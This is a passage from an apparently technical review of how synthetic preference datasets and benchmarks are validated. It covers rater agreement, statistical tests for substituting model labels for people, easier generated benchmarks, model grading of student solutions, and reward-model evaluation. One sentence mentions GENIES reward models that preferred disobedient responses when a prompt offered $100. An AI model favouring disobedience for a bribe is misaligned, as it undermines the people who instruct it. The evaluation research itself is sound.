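|---|---|---|
| Human consensus matches the label | 24 of 50 (48%) | 11 of 50 (22%) |
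| Human consensus contradicts the label | 7 of 50 (14%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| No human consensus | 19 of 50 (38%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |
| Agreement where a consensus exists | 24 of 31 (77.4%) | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |

The filter mostly removed pairs on which people couldn't agree either. The difference in consensus rates is statistically significant, while people contradicted about the same share of labels in both groups (second row). The last row suggests that the filter removed wrong labels, but this evidence is weaker, because chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 77.4% and 57.9% about one time in five. Removing pairs that people disagree on is still useful, especially for a test set, but it is different from removing wrong labels.

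The annotators judged both the kept and the discarded pairs, so weighting the results by the size of each group gives an estimate of agreement before filtering. The labels matched about 72% of consensus judgements at that stage, which means the filter raised agreement by five or six points. If a human consensus would confirm the labels of 22% of all the discarded pairs, the filter also threw away about 700 good pairs. Ryu and colleagues still had enough data, since they needed only 2,400 of the pairs they had kept.

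### What a consensus leaves out

The 77.4% covers only 31 of the 50 kept pairs, but a reward model also trains on the labels for the other 19. Across all 50 pairs, 86% of the labels are right if all 19 are right, and 48% if all 19 are wrong. If each of the 19 is equally likely to be right or wrong, the expected share is 67%.

The problem is worse for the separate labels on grammar, faithfulness to the original meaning, and fluency. Agreement was highest for grammar, at 92.3%, but that figure covers only the 13 pairs on which the annotators reached a consensus, 12 of which matched. The annotators reached no consensus on the other 37 pairs, perhaps because both corrections were already grammatical. The models still had to pick a winner on grammar, so many of those labels may record a difference that people can't see.

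A consensus is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because guessing often produces one. If four people toss coins, at least three will get the same side 62.5% of the time, and any two will match half the time. On the kept pairs, the annotators reached a consensus 62% of the time, and two annotators gave the same answer 49.7% of the time. They probably did better than chance, because they could also answer "difficult", which makes a consensus harder to reach, but the paper doesn't report how often they gave that answer. Their consensus matched 24 of 31 labels, which is better evidence that they weren't guessing, since guesses would match that many or more only about one time in 600.

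### A model that agrees with the majority

People agreed even less in a study of persuasive writing. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to judge which of two arguments was more persuasive. To check whether its choices reflected human opinion, they recruited 288 people online and showed each person 10 pairs from a set of 50, all arguing for a ban on single-use plastics. This gave about 58 votes per pair.

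Two people who judged the same pair of arguments chose the same one only 56.0% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.118. GPT-5-mini chose the majority's favourite on 72.0% of pairs. These figures measure different things, since the first compares one person with another and the second compares the model with the pooled opinion of dozens.

A simple model of rater error shows how far apart such figures can be. Assume that every pair has a right answer, that each rater finds it with probability r, and that one rater's mistakes are independent of another's. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so human-human agreement is

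H = r² + (1 − r)²

which rearranges to

2H − 1 = (2r − 1)²

The formula 2H − 1 = (2r − 1)² contains a square because both raters make mistakes. Bamberger's participants agreed with each other 56% of the time (H), so 2H − 1 is 0.12. The square root of 0.12 is 0.346, so r, the share of the time each rater is right, is 67.3%.

A majority vote removes most of this noise. If 58 people are each right 67.3% of the time, their majority is right on more than 99% of pairs. Participants would then match the majority about 67% of the time, the figure to compare with the model's 72%. On 50 pairs, the model's 95% Wilson interval is 58% to 82%, so the study doesn't establish that GPT-5-mini judges persuasiveness better than a typical participant.

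The pairs probably weren't all equally hard. At the other extreme, raters might all agree on 12% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. Two raters would still agree 56% of the time, but each rater would match the majority only 56% of the time instead of 67%. The real rate of matching the majority is probably between those two figures.

### The ceiling that raters set

The same reasoning applies to dataset labels. If the labels are right with probability l and their errors are independent of the rater's, then agreement between the rater and the labels is

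A = lr + (1 − l)(1 − r)

or

2A − 1 = (2l − 1)(2r − 1)

In Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data, H is 0.63, so 2H − 1 is 0.26, its square root is 0.51, and r is 75.5%. If every label were right (l = 1), A would equal r, so a rater would match only about 75.5% of the labels. If the labels were 90% accurate, a rater would match 70.4% of them.

| Human-human agreement | Estimated accuracy of one rater, and highest possible agreement with the labels |
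|---|---|
| 56% | 67.3% |
| 63% | 75.5% |
| 68% | 80.0% |
| 80% | 88.7% |
| 90% | 94.7% |

The ceiling applies even where the model behind it doesn't fit. No labels can match raters more often than the majority's choice would, and the formula gives the highest agreement rate the majority's choice can achieve. Differences in difficulty between pairs can only lower the rate it actually achieves. Agreement well above the ceiling is therefore a warning sign that the raters who checked the labels may have been more skilled than those who supplied H, or may have seen the labels first.

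The formula also gives the minimum agreement between raters needed for a given rate of agreement with the labels. For an average rater to match 97% of labels, as in the blind check of the RPR dataset, two such raters would have to agree with each other at least 94% of the time. That is plausible for pairs that come with a stated criterion.

Using the majority vote of more raters raises the ceiling on agreement. If each rater is right with probability r, a majority of three is right with probability r²(3 − 2r), which is 84.9% when r is 75.5%. With five raters it is about 90%. The same reasoning applies to Chang and colleagues' check of customer-service transcripts, in which two raters agreed on 68% of pairs and a majority of three matched 73.3% of the unfiltered labels. Agreement of 68% implies that each rater was right 80% of the time and the majority 89.6%. Using the majority's accuracy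 in place of r gives a label accuracy, l, of 79%. So the unfiltered labels may have been about as accurate as a single rater, and better than the raw 73.3% suggests. The calculation can't be repeated for the filtered labels without the human-human agreement on those pairs.

### Two ways for the estimate to fail

The estimate of l is reliable only if the raters' errors and the labels' errors are independent. For example, 20 of 100 pairs might contain a fluent but wrong response that every rater and the model that wrote the labels prefer. On the other 80, each rater and the labels are right 90% of the time, independently. Two raters would then agree on 85.6% of all the pairs, as would a rater and the labels. The formula would estimate that the labels are 92% accurate, but they are right on only 72 of the 100 pairs.

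Adding more raters would not help, because the majority would still be wrong on the same 20 pairs and its accuracy would only move closer to 80%. A preference for longer answers, which people and models share, can cause these errors.

The second kind of failure occurs when a pair has no single right answer. Suppose half of all readers firmly prefer short replies and the other half firmly prefer detailed ones. Two readers drawn at random agree half the time, so the formula puts r at 50%, as if they were choosing at random, even though each may be perfectly consistent. If 75.5% of readers share one taste and the rest have the other, human-human agreement is 63%, the same as for careless raters who share one standard. The best labels still agree with raters 75.5% of the time, but l now measures how often a label matches the majority's taste.

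Researchers can distinguish careless raters from raters with different tastes by asking the same people to judge the same pairs again. Raters with firm tastes will make the same choices both times, even when they disagree with each other. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study often contradicted themselves, so at least some disagreement over ordinary responses is probably noise.

### Leaving one rater out

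Researchers can also use the raters' own disagreement as a standard for judging the labels, without estimating accuracy. If the labels agree with a group of people as well as one of its members does, a researcher can argue that they are an acceptable substitute for that person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this idea into a statistical procedure. It needs at least three raters who have all judged a shared sample, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

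The analyst sets one rater aside, then scores that rater and the model on each pair by the share of the remaining raters who made the same choice. For a synthetic preference dataset, the dataset label takes the model's place. The label and the rater each get an advantage probability, which is the share of pairs on which one scores at least as high as the other. A tie therefore counts in favour of both.

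The next step is a significance test with a margin in the label's favour. Human judgements cost more, so the test allows the label to do slightly worse. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin ε of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Let d be +1 on a pair where the rater scores higher, −1 where the label does and 0 for a tie. With d̄ as the average over n pairs and s as the standard deviation, the test statistic is

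t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

A negative enough value means the label is not worse than this rater by more than the margin. With fewer than 30 pairs, the analyst should use a test that doesn't assume a normal distribution.

The analyst then repeats the comparison with each of the other raters set aside. Several tests offer several chances of a false positive, and these tests also depend on each other because they share the same judgements. Calderon and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results to 5%. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with

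(i / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

Under the correction, a test counts as a win for the label if its p-value is at or below the largest p-value that meets its threshold. The winning rate is the share of raters whose tests are wins for the label, and the label passes if that rate is at least 50%.

### A worked example with fifty pairs

Suppose that three skilled raters judge the same 50 pairs, with these results:

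| Who disagrees with the label | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 27 |
| Only rater 1 | 8 |
| Only rater 2 | 5 |
| Only rater 3 | 0 |
| Two of the raters | 6 |
| All three raters | 4 |

Two raters agree with each other 75% of the time on average, and a rater agrees with the label just as often. The label matches the raters' majority choice on 40 of the 50 pairs.

When rater 1 is left out, the label scores higher on the 8 pairs where only rater 1 disagrees with it. Rater 1 scores higher on the 4 pairs where all three raters disagree with the label. The other 38 pairs are ties, because rater 1 agrees with the label or the two remaining raters disagree with each other. So d̄ is (4 − 8) / 50, or −0.08, and s is 0.488. With a margin of 0.15, t is −3.33.

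| Rater left out | Label scores higher | Rater scores higher | Ties | p-value, margin 0.15 | p-value, margin 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 8 | 4 | 38 | 0.0008 | 0.006 |
| Rater 2 | 5 | 4 | 41 | 0.004 | 0.027 |
| Rater 3 | 0 | 4 | 46 | 0.038 | 0.30 |

With three tests, the corrected thresholds are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. At a margin of 0.15, the label beats raters 1 and 2, but the result for rater 3 is significant only without the correction. The winning rate is two thirds, so the label passes. At a margin of 0.10, the label beats only rater 1 and fails.

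The choice of margin decides the outcome here, and Calderon and colleagues report something similar for real data. Almost every model they tested passed on almost every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and almost none passed when it was below 0.05. They accept any margin a researcher can reasonably justify, but researchers should choose it before they see the results.

Calderon and colleagues also recommend the average advantage probability for comparing models. In the example it is 92%, because the label loses to a rater only on the 4 pairs where all three reject it. Ties account for most of this figure, which makes it look much better than the label's 80% match with the majority. A labeller choosing at random would disagree with all three raters on about half of the 31 unanimous pairs and would still score 69%.

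GPT-5-mini's advantage probability in the persuasiveness study was 84.1%, which also needs to be compared with baselines. If a randomly chosen participant took the model's place, that person would tie with another participant on 56% of pairs and win about half of the rest, for a score of 78%. Coin flips would score between 66% and 72%. The model therefore scored about 6 points higher than a randomly chosen participant would and about 12 to 18 points higher than chance.

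The same figure shows that most of the model's errors were on close votes. The model opposed the majority on 28% of pairs, and participants sided with the majority against it on 15.9% of all pairs. So on the pairs the model got "wrong", only about 57% of people had sided with the majority.

### When the test misleads

The test was run on six models from 2024, using human comparisons of chatbot conversations from MT-Bench, a widely used set of test questions. The expert raters agreed on 66% of comparisons. None of the models passed, even with the most generous recommended margin, although GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time. Calderon and colleagues note that disagreement among raters makes the test harder to pass, because it is hard to tell whether the model or the excluded person is closer to the other raters. A failure can therefore mean that the labels are poor, that the raters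 disagree too much, or that there are too few pairs.

The test can also be too easy when the human raters are careless. In simulations, a model compared with such raters passed with fewer items. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report human-human agreement alongside the result and to use a smaller margin when that agreement is low.

Another limitation is that each rater has to judge at least 30 shared items, but large preference studies often collect only a few judgements from each of many people. Participants in the persuasiveness study judged ten pairs each, too few for the usual version of the test.

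### A test without shared raters

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a version of the test that compares whole panels instead of individual raters, so it doesn't require a record of who made which judgement. It requires only that each item have at least three human judgements.

The procedure draws a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human judgements for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one judgement per item with the model's and calculates alpha again. Repeating this several hundred times shows how much the change in alpha depends on which items and judgements were drawn. The model passes if the new alpha, plus a margin, is higher than the original in at least 95% of the repetitions.

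The margin depends on how much people disagree. With the default setting and three judgements per panel, it is

ε = 0.1 × (1 − alpha)

so disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. If alpha is 0.5 for the human panels, the mixed panels may fall to 0.45.

On the 50 pairs in the worked example, replacing a rater with the label would raise alpha by about 0.01, from 0.49 to 0.50. The label would still fail because the change is too uncertain with so few pairs. Passing would take about 250 pairs with the same pattern. Both tests check whether the labels can replace a person, but they can give different results on the same judgements.

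Omar and colleagues tested their method on simulated raters, where they knew the right answers. With 200 items, it accepted 98% of models that made fewer errors than people, and fewer than 5% of those that made more. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the better models. They also had one real dataset with known answers, in which people had sorted photographs into categories. There, the method accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

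They then applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations under a standard prompt, and in 95 when the researchers chose the best prompt for each. The result depended mainly on the dataset. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, for instance, but none passed on judging how persuasive a text was.

### When agreement is too low to test

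Omar and colleagues recommend their test only when alpha among people is at least 0.2. In a forced choice between two responses, that means two people agree about 60% of the time. Alpha was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between AI-generated outputs, including those for images (0.12) and synthetic voices (0.01).

The threshold exists because the margin grows as agreement falls. Replacing one of three human judgements with a coin toss lowers alpha by two thirds. An alpha of 0.118, as in the persuasiveness study, would fall by 0.079. That is within the margin of 0.088, so a coin would pass with enough pairs. In this simple case, a coin can pass whenever alpha is below 0.13. In the simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1.

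The margin is also generous at agreement levels common for chatbot replies. If two people agree 63% of the time and the error model from earlier holds, each person is right 75.5% of the time. Given enough pairs, labels that are right only 65% of the time would pass. Passing means the labels add little further disagreement, and a dataset's users may want more than that.

A pooled test can also hide disagreement between groups. Omar and colleagues tested models against judgements of whether chatbot conversations were safe, made by annotators from 13 overlapping demographic groups. Four models passed when the researchers drew panels from all the annotators. Only one of the four passed within every group, and the other three narrowly failed among Latinx annotators. For a preference dataset, this means labels can match the overall majority and still poorly reflect what some users want.

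### Errors that people and models share

Neither test can detect a mistake that nearly everyone makes. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for choices between categories, a labeller gets the best possible score under their test by always picking the majority's answer. Labels that repeat the majority's mistakes therefore score perfectly, and labels that correct them lose points. Omar and colleagues state the same limitation for their own test. When they simulated people and models that tended towards the same wrong answers, the test still rejected most models that made more errors than people, but it could not detect that the people were wrong.

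Comparing models with people can reveal a bias only if people don't share it. Ryu and colleagues checked whether their three models favoured rewritten sentences over lightly corrected ones. When the annotators reached a consensus on such a pair, they preferred the rewrite 83.3% of the time, while the models preferred it 66.7% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models don't favour rewrites too much. However, there appear to have been only 12 of these pairs, and the comparison would look the same if fluent rewrites also led people to overlook changes in meaning.

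The models may also share errors with each other. Ryu and colleagues had the same three models judge corrections that people had already compared for another benchmark. Individually, the models matched the human choice on 76.0%, 80.5% and 75.5% of pairs. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have matched the human choice about 87% of the time and a unanimous verdict about 98% of the time, but the actual figures were 79.0% and 83.1%.

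This shortfall could arise because the models make the same mistakes, or because some of the human choices are wrong and the models that are right all disagree with them. The agreement rates can't distinguish between these explanations. If the human choices were right about 83% of the time, that alone would produce most of the shortfall.

Resolving this requires answers from outside the rater pool. Researchers can run code or check factual claims against a reliable source. Calderon and colleagues also describe a version of their test for cases where a single trusted expert is available. The expert judges a sample, and the test compares how well the model and a group of ordinary raters each match the expert. If the model and the ordinary raters share a misconception, both score lower, unless the expert shares it too.

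## Valid items in an easier benchmark

A dataset with correct labels can still be a poor test if it is too easy, covers too little of its subject, or ranks models in the wrong order. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasovic (2025) had a language model regenerate parts of two human-written benchmarks. They checked the new items one by one, then compared models' scores on the original and new versions. Most of the new items passed the check, but they generally made an easier test.

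Both benchmarks contain questions about short passages, not preference pairs, so the effects could be quite different in size for preference datasets. But makers of preference datasets also inspect items one at a time and then use the whole set to compare models, so two general lessons carry over. Authors and outsiders can disagree about which items are valid, and a set of valid items isn't necessarily a good test.

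### Sixteen items, then a hundred

One of the benchmarks, CondaQA, tests whether a model understands negation. Each question is about what follows from a negated statement in a passage, such as the statement that adult manatees lack canine teeth. Each question also comes with three edited versions of the passage. A paraphrase edit keeps the meaning but removes the negating word, a scope edit changes what the negating word applies to, and an affirmative edit undoes the negation. The other benchmark, DROP, tests reasoning about quantities, often in reports of football games. A compositional edit adds a step of reasoning to a DROP question.

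OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote new questions and edits for both benchmarks. Gill and colleagues revised their prompts repeatedly, and after each revision one of them judged whether 16 new items met the benchmark's definitions. All 16 questions from the sixth DROP prompt did, but when the same author judged 115 questions from that prompt, 88.7% were valid. For the compositional edit prompt, 13 of 16 edits were valid in the small sample and 65 of 100 in the larger one.

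Small samples could explain much of this. A prompt with a true rate of 88.7% would score 16 out of 16 about 15% of the time. The researchers also tried several prompts and kept ones that had scored well, so luck probably raised the scores of the prompts they kept. Anyone who tunes a generator against small samples needs a larger, fresh sample for the published figure.

### Outside raters and the same items

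Gill and colleagues then paid 16 researchers and doctoral students in language processing to compare generated items with human-written ones, shown in random order. The raters chose which item better fitted the definition and could mark either as invalid. They compared 31 questions and 93 edits from CondaQA, and 32 questions and 32 edits from DROP.

| Item | Generated, author accepts | Generated, outsiders accept | Human-written, outsiders accept |
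|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 77.4% | 64.5% | 58.1% |
| CondaQA paraphrase edits | 90.3% | 77.4% | 64.5% |
| CondaQA scope edits | 87.1% | 64.5% | 61.3% |
| CondaQA affirmative edits | 93.5% | 83.9% | 90.3% |
| DROP questions | 84.4% | 81.2% | 78.1% |
| DROP compositional edits | 53.1% | 78.1% | 84.4% |

The largest gap on CondaQA is for scope edits, where the author accepted 27 of 31 and the outsiders accepted 20. The published percentages imply that the author alone accepted eight of these edits and an outsider alone accepted one.

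Raters can also accept items at similar rates but disagree about which ones are valid. The author accepted 24 of the generated CondaQA questions and the outsiders accepted 20, but only 15 questions were accepted by both. If their verdicts were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 15 or 16.

Authors are sometimes stricter than outsiders. On compositional edits, the outsiders accepted all 17 that the author had accepted and eight more. Perhaps the author knew the task well enough to notice when an edit only seemed to add a step.

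The outsiders' rejection of a third of the generated scope edits also doesn't show that a third were bad, because they rejected even more of the human-written ones, which came from a careful crowdsourcing effort. Each outsider saw only about four passages and had to apply unfamiliar definitions. Choosing between two responses, as in the in-house check of the RPR dataset, is simpler, so the gap there is probably smaller.

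### Why raters liked the generated items

The outsiders preferred the generated item to the human-written one more often than the reverse in all six categories except compositional edits. The preference was stronger among the 120 generated items that both the author and an outsider had accepted, which won 49 comparisons, lost 15 and tied 56. But this count leaves out weak generated items and keeps weak human-written ones, so it favours the generated items.

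Gill and colleagues think the generated items did well because they were simpler and followed the definitions more closely. The people who wrote the original items interpreted the definitions slightly differently and sometimes added their own touches. These differences look like flaws next to an item that follows the definition exactly, even if a rater would have accepted the original by itself.

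The task also gave raters no reason to prefer a more difficult item. They had to choose the item that better met the specification, and according to the instructions for scope edits, the goal wasn't to make edits "hard for some model in particular".

Model judges can show the same preference. In *CHIMERA* (2026), two models ranked problems by overall quality without knowing their source. On average, they scored problems by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro above human-written ones from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. *CHIMERA* presents this as evidence that the generated problems are comparable in clarity and depth, but a quality ranking doesn't measure how hard a problem is to solve.

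### The same models on both versions

To measure difficulty, Gill and colleagues gave both versions to five models. They used only generated items that an author had accepted, and had 59 crowdworkers answer the questions. They kept a generated question if at least two of three workers gave the same answer. Collecting the answers cost $1,744, about seven times as much as the outsiders' comparison.

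In the table, the DROP score measures how closely the words in a model's answer match those in the reference answer, with 100 as a perfect match. A CondaQA bundle counts as correct only if the model answers the question correctly for all four passages.

| Model | DROP questions, original to generated | CondaQA questions, original to generated | CondaQA bundles, original to generated |
|---|---|---|---|
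| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 to 81.8 | 76.7% to 79.7% | 39.5% to 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 to 84.8 | 69.8% to 84.1% | 37.2% to 47.7% |
| o3-mini | 74.3 to 90.9 | 72.4% to 83.1% | 41.9% to 52.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.5 to 74.6 | 81.0% to 81.4% | 51.2% to 36.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 57.9 to 75.8 | 70.7% to 76.3% | 39.5% to 38.6% |

Every model scored higher on the generated DROP questions than on the originals, by 21 points on average. Llama 3.3 gained even more than GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the questions, so any advantage GPT-4 Turbo had on its own questions can't explain the gap. Memorisation can't explain it either, because the originals have been public for years and models trained on them should have scored higher on them.

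The gains on CondaQA were smaller. Llama 3.3 was an exception on several measures, barely improving on single questions and doing much worse on bundles. It answered correctly on both an original passage and its scope edit 67.3% of the time with human-written items and 57.1% with generated ones.

The DROP gap may overstate how much easier the generated questions are. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the original questions in this comparison and 84.8 on the generated ones, but it scored 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the original test set. The originals in the comparison were questions for which earlier researchers had written compositional edits, and they may have been unusually hard. Gill and colleagues considered whether numerical answers explained the low score, but the generated set had even more of those.

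The crowdworker filter may also have widened the gap. It makes the reference answers more reliable by removing ambiguous questions, but it probably also removes some that are hard but unambiguous. Pitis and colleagues accepted a similar trade-off when they selected pairs that people would agree on.

### Easier tests and model rankings

An easier test can still rank models correctly. On DROP questions, the five models finished in the same order on the human-written and generated versions. But on CondaQA, Llama 3.3 went from first to last on bundles, and GPT-4o went from last to first on single questions. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated benchmarks can't yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models.

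The evidence for this is thin, though. Each version had only about 44 bundles, and on the originals, all the models except Llama 3.3 scored within two bundles of each other. Llama's lead also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. In the main test, each model answered for all four passages in one conversation. When the models answered for each passage in a separate conversation, Llama's score on the original bundles fell from 51.2% to 27.9%, and o3-mini led on both versions. The human-written bundles therefore didn't give a stable ranking either.

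### How valid questions make a weak test

One DROP passage describes a football game with five touchdowns. A person wrote the question "How many more yards was the last touchdown than the first?" To answer it, a model has to put the touchdowns in order, find two distances and subtract. GPT-4 Turbo generated a question about how many touchdowns Kevin Smith scored in total. A model can answer that one without counting, because the passage describes Smith's winning catch as "his second of the game". A rater who missed that phrase would probably think the question required counting and accept both questions.

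A rater who judges items one at a time can't see what proportion of the generated questions are simpler than their human-written counterparts. Not all of them were, but the proportion matters. The generated CondaQA questions averaged 18 words and the human-written ones 27, a noticeable difference between the sets but not a fault in any single question.

Changing the proportions of routine and tricky questions can reverse a ranking even if every item is valid and every reference answer is correct. Suppose model A gets 95% of routine questions right and 60% of tricky ones, while model B gets 90% and 70%. Model A scores higher overall only if more than two-thirds of the questions are routine.

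| Share of tricky questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| 10% | 91.5% | 88.0% |

Model B wins on the balanced set and model A wins on the routine one. Raters would find nothing wrong with either set.

The same can happen with preference pairs. If the worse response usually has an obvious flaw, as in most GENIES datasets, the benchmark will mostly measure whether a model notices obvious flaws. The model that does this best may not be the best at comparing two good responses.

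### Grading real students and imitation students

Synthetic material can also make model judges look more reliable than they are. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 solutions that high-school students had written to 14 exam problems. For each one, a language model played a student and wrote another solution to the same problem. Human experts graded both sets by the same process, and the scores were spread similarly. Four models then graded every solution using a reference answer and a marking scheme.

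| Judge | Same score as the expert, synthetic | Same score, real | Off by two points or more, synthetic | Off by two or more, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

All four models did better on the synthetic solutions, although DeepSeek-V3.2 made nearly as many large errors on them as on the real ones. People could grade the real solutions consistently. When a second person regraded 50 of them blind, the two human scores matched exactly on 82% and never differed by two points or more.

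Mao and colleagues suggest that models make more uniform mistakes than students do. They compared embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) of the faulty parts of each solution, and found that synthetic mistakes lay about 35% closer to their nearest neighbours than student mistakes did. Presentation seems to matter less. The researchers took 72 student solutions that Gemini 3 Pro had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in textbook style without changing the reasoning. Gemini still misgraded 89% of them by at least two points.

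Other differences between the student and synthetic solutions could contribute to the gap. The students' handwriting went through text recognition and machine translation, which may have introduced errors despite several rounds of checking. The synthetic solutions came mostly from small models, several of them from the Qwen family. Without the Qwen solutions, the synthetic mistakes were only 15% closer together, so some of the uniformity came from using closely related models.

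The judges' order hardly changed between the two sets. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus swapped first and second place in the ranking by large errors, while GPT-5.2 stayed third and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed last. The synthetic set would have worked fairly well for choosing a judge, but it would have given a misleading estimate of how often that judge would misgrade a real student.

The error rates may not apply to preference pairs, because these judges scored one solution at a time. Many of the errors the researchers examined came from judges being too lenient, and a judge that is equally lenient to both responses can still pick the better one.

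*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) found a smaller gap on harder mathematics. Models graded 48 human-curated and 48 synthetic samples. Their agreement with the reference grades, measured by a form of kappa that penalises large errors more heavily, was 0.07 lower on the human-curated samples. The models' results on the two sets correlated at 0.89.

### How far the result extends

Gill and colleagues tested two datasets and one generator, an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. They acknowledge that another model might write more valid items, but note that those items wouldn't necessarily be harder.

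Newer generators have sometimes reproduced the model rankings from human benchmarks quite well. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had 13 models write questions about passages from 12 datasets. They pooled the questions from five of these generators and compared how models ranked on them with how they ranked on human-written questions. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.91 for multiple-choice questions and 0.61 for open-ended ones.

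The 0.91 is encouraging, but the task was easier than the one Gill and colleagues set. The models being ranked varied from very small to very large, so many comparisons weren't close. A language model had also reworded most of the human-written questions and added incorrect answer options to them, so the two sets were more alike than their origins suggest.

The results still depended on the choice of generator. GPT-4.1 mini wrote multiple-choice questions so easy that every model scored close to 100%, and the rank correlation fell to 0.75. Longer questions tended to be easier in this study, perhaps because the extra detail helped the models. But the generated CondaQA questions were easier despite being shorter, so length doesn't reliably predict difficulty.

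In another test, based on textbooks, Majurski and Matuszek reviewed 120 generated questions themselves and found that 111 were well formed with correct answers. That rate would be typical of checks in this field, but the review couldn't have revealed the problem with GPT-4.1 mini, because its questions could all be correct and still fail to separate the models.

*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) reports a similar pattern for library cataloguing, where model rankings carried over from generated documents to natural text more reliably than scores did.

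Results were much worse when AI agents had to build cheap substitutes for long coding benchmarks. In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent 16 hours and showed it how seven models had scored on the original. They then tested those models and three others on the ten finished benchmarks. The substitutes put between 41% and 69% of model pairs in the same order as the original, compared with 50% for random guessing. In six of the ten, the spread of scores was less than half that of the original. Replacing long coding jobs with 40 to 65 new tasks is harder than rewriting reading questions, but these agents were explicitly told to preserve the ranking and got feedback on how well they were doing.

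Developers can also try to raise difficulty directly. *CoDiQ* (2026) describes a method for generating harder questions that remain well posed and solvable. But *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) warns that making problems longer or more complex often adds ambiguity faster than real difficulty, so each attempt to make items harder needs a new validity check. With preference pairs, making the flaws in the worse response subtler will lower human agreement, and researchers then have to find out whether the pairs became harder or the labels less reliable.

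An easy test can still detect a specific failure. Gill and colleagues recommend generated items for large, cheap tests of basic abilities, much as programmers test small parts of their code. If a model fails questions that people find easy, the failure is informative. One example is the GENIES reward models that preferred disobedient responses when a prompt offered $100. A high score is weaker evidence, because the model might still fail on harder cases.

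Synthetic data can also be good enough for comparing evaluation methods. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) describes a way to test automatic scoring methods on texts that a model has damaged by controlled amounts. For question answering, the results correlated above 0.9 with those from human judgements. According to the paper, a new task or language may still need some human judgements to confirm that the method works there.

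### What item-by-item checks leave untested

Raters can't assess coverage from single items because it is a property of the whole set, and they would also need to know what the set should contain. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) has experts help specify this before generation, then measures coverage and diversity separately from how realistic the content and style are. For a preference dataset, researchers could list the kinds of request and flaw that matter, then count the pairs that involve each.

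Measuring difficulty requires running models on the items, ideally alongside human-written items on the same material. Human agreement is a poor substitute because people may agree both on easy pairs and on hard pairs that have a definite answer.

Detecting shortcuts requires testing a model without the information it is supposed to use. Pitis and colleagues did this by removing the criterion from their preference pairs. A baseline that uses only response length serves the same purpose.

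Checking a ranking requires a trusted comparison set and several models of similar ability, since almost any test can separate a very weak model from a very strong one. The comparison set should be large enough to produce a stable ranking. The CondaQA set, with about 44 bundles, was too small. Even if the two rankings matched, that wouldn't show that a reward model with a higher score will train a better language model.

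## Testing a benchmark against what happens after training

Developers mostly want to use a reward-model benchmark to predict which reward model will train the best language model. Researchers can test this by training the same language model with several reward models and checking whether the benchmark ranked the reward models in the same order as the resulting language models. For choosing a reward model, this test matters more than rater agreement, because a benchmark can rank reward models correctly despite some wrong labels, or incorrectly even when raters agree with every label.

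### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, made an early attempt to test a benchmark against what happens after training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), combines 16,038 pairs of chatbot replies that 6,120 Arena visitors voted on with 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding problems. Each of those 2,555 prompts comes with 32 responses from a single model.

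The researchers scored reward models on 12 metrics. The simplest is accuracy in predicting the voters' choices. Other metrics compare a reward model's overall ranking of 20 chatbots with the voters' ranking, or measure how often the model picks a correct answer from 32 options.

The researchers then took nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. The highest-scoring response to each prompt and a randomly chosen lower one formed a preference pair. The researchers trained a copy of the same Llama model on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. Arena visitors then cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the resulting models.

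| Reward model | Accuracy on hard prompts | Match with voters' ranking of chatbots | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
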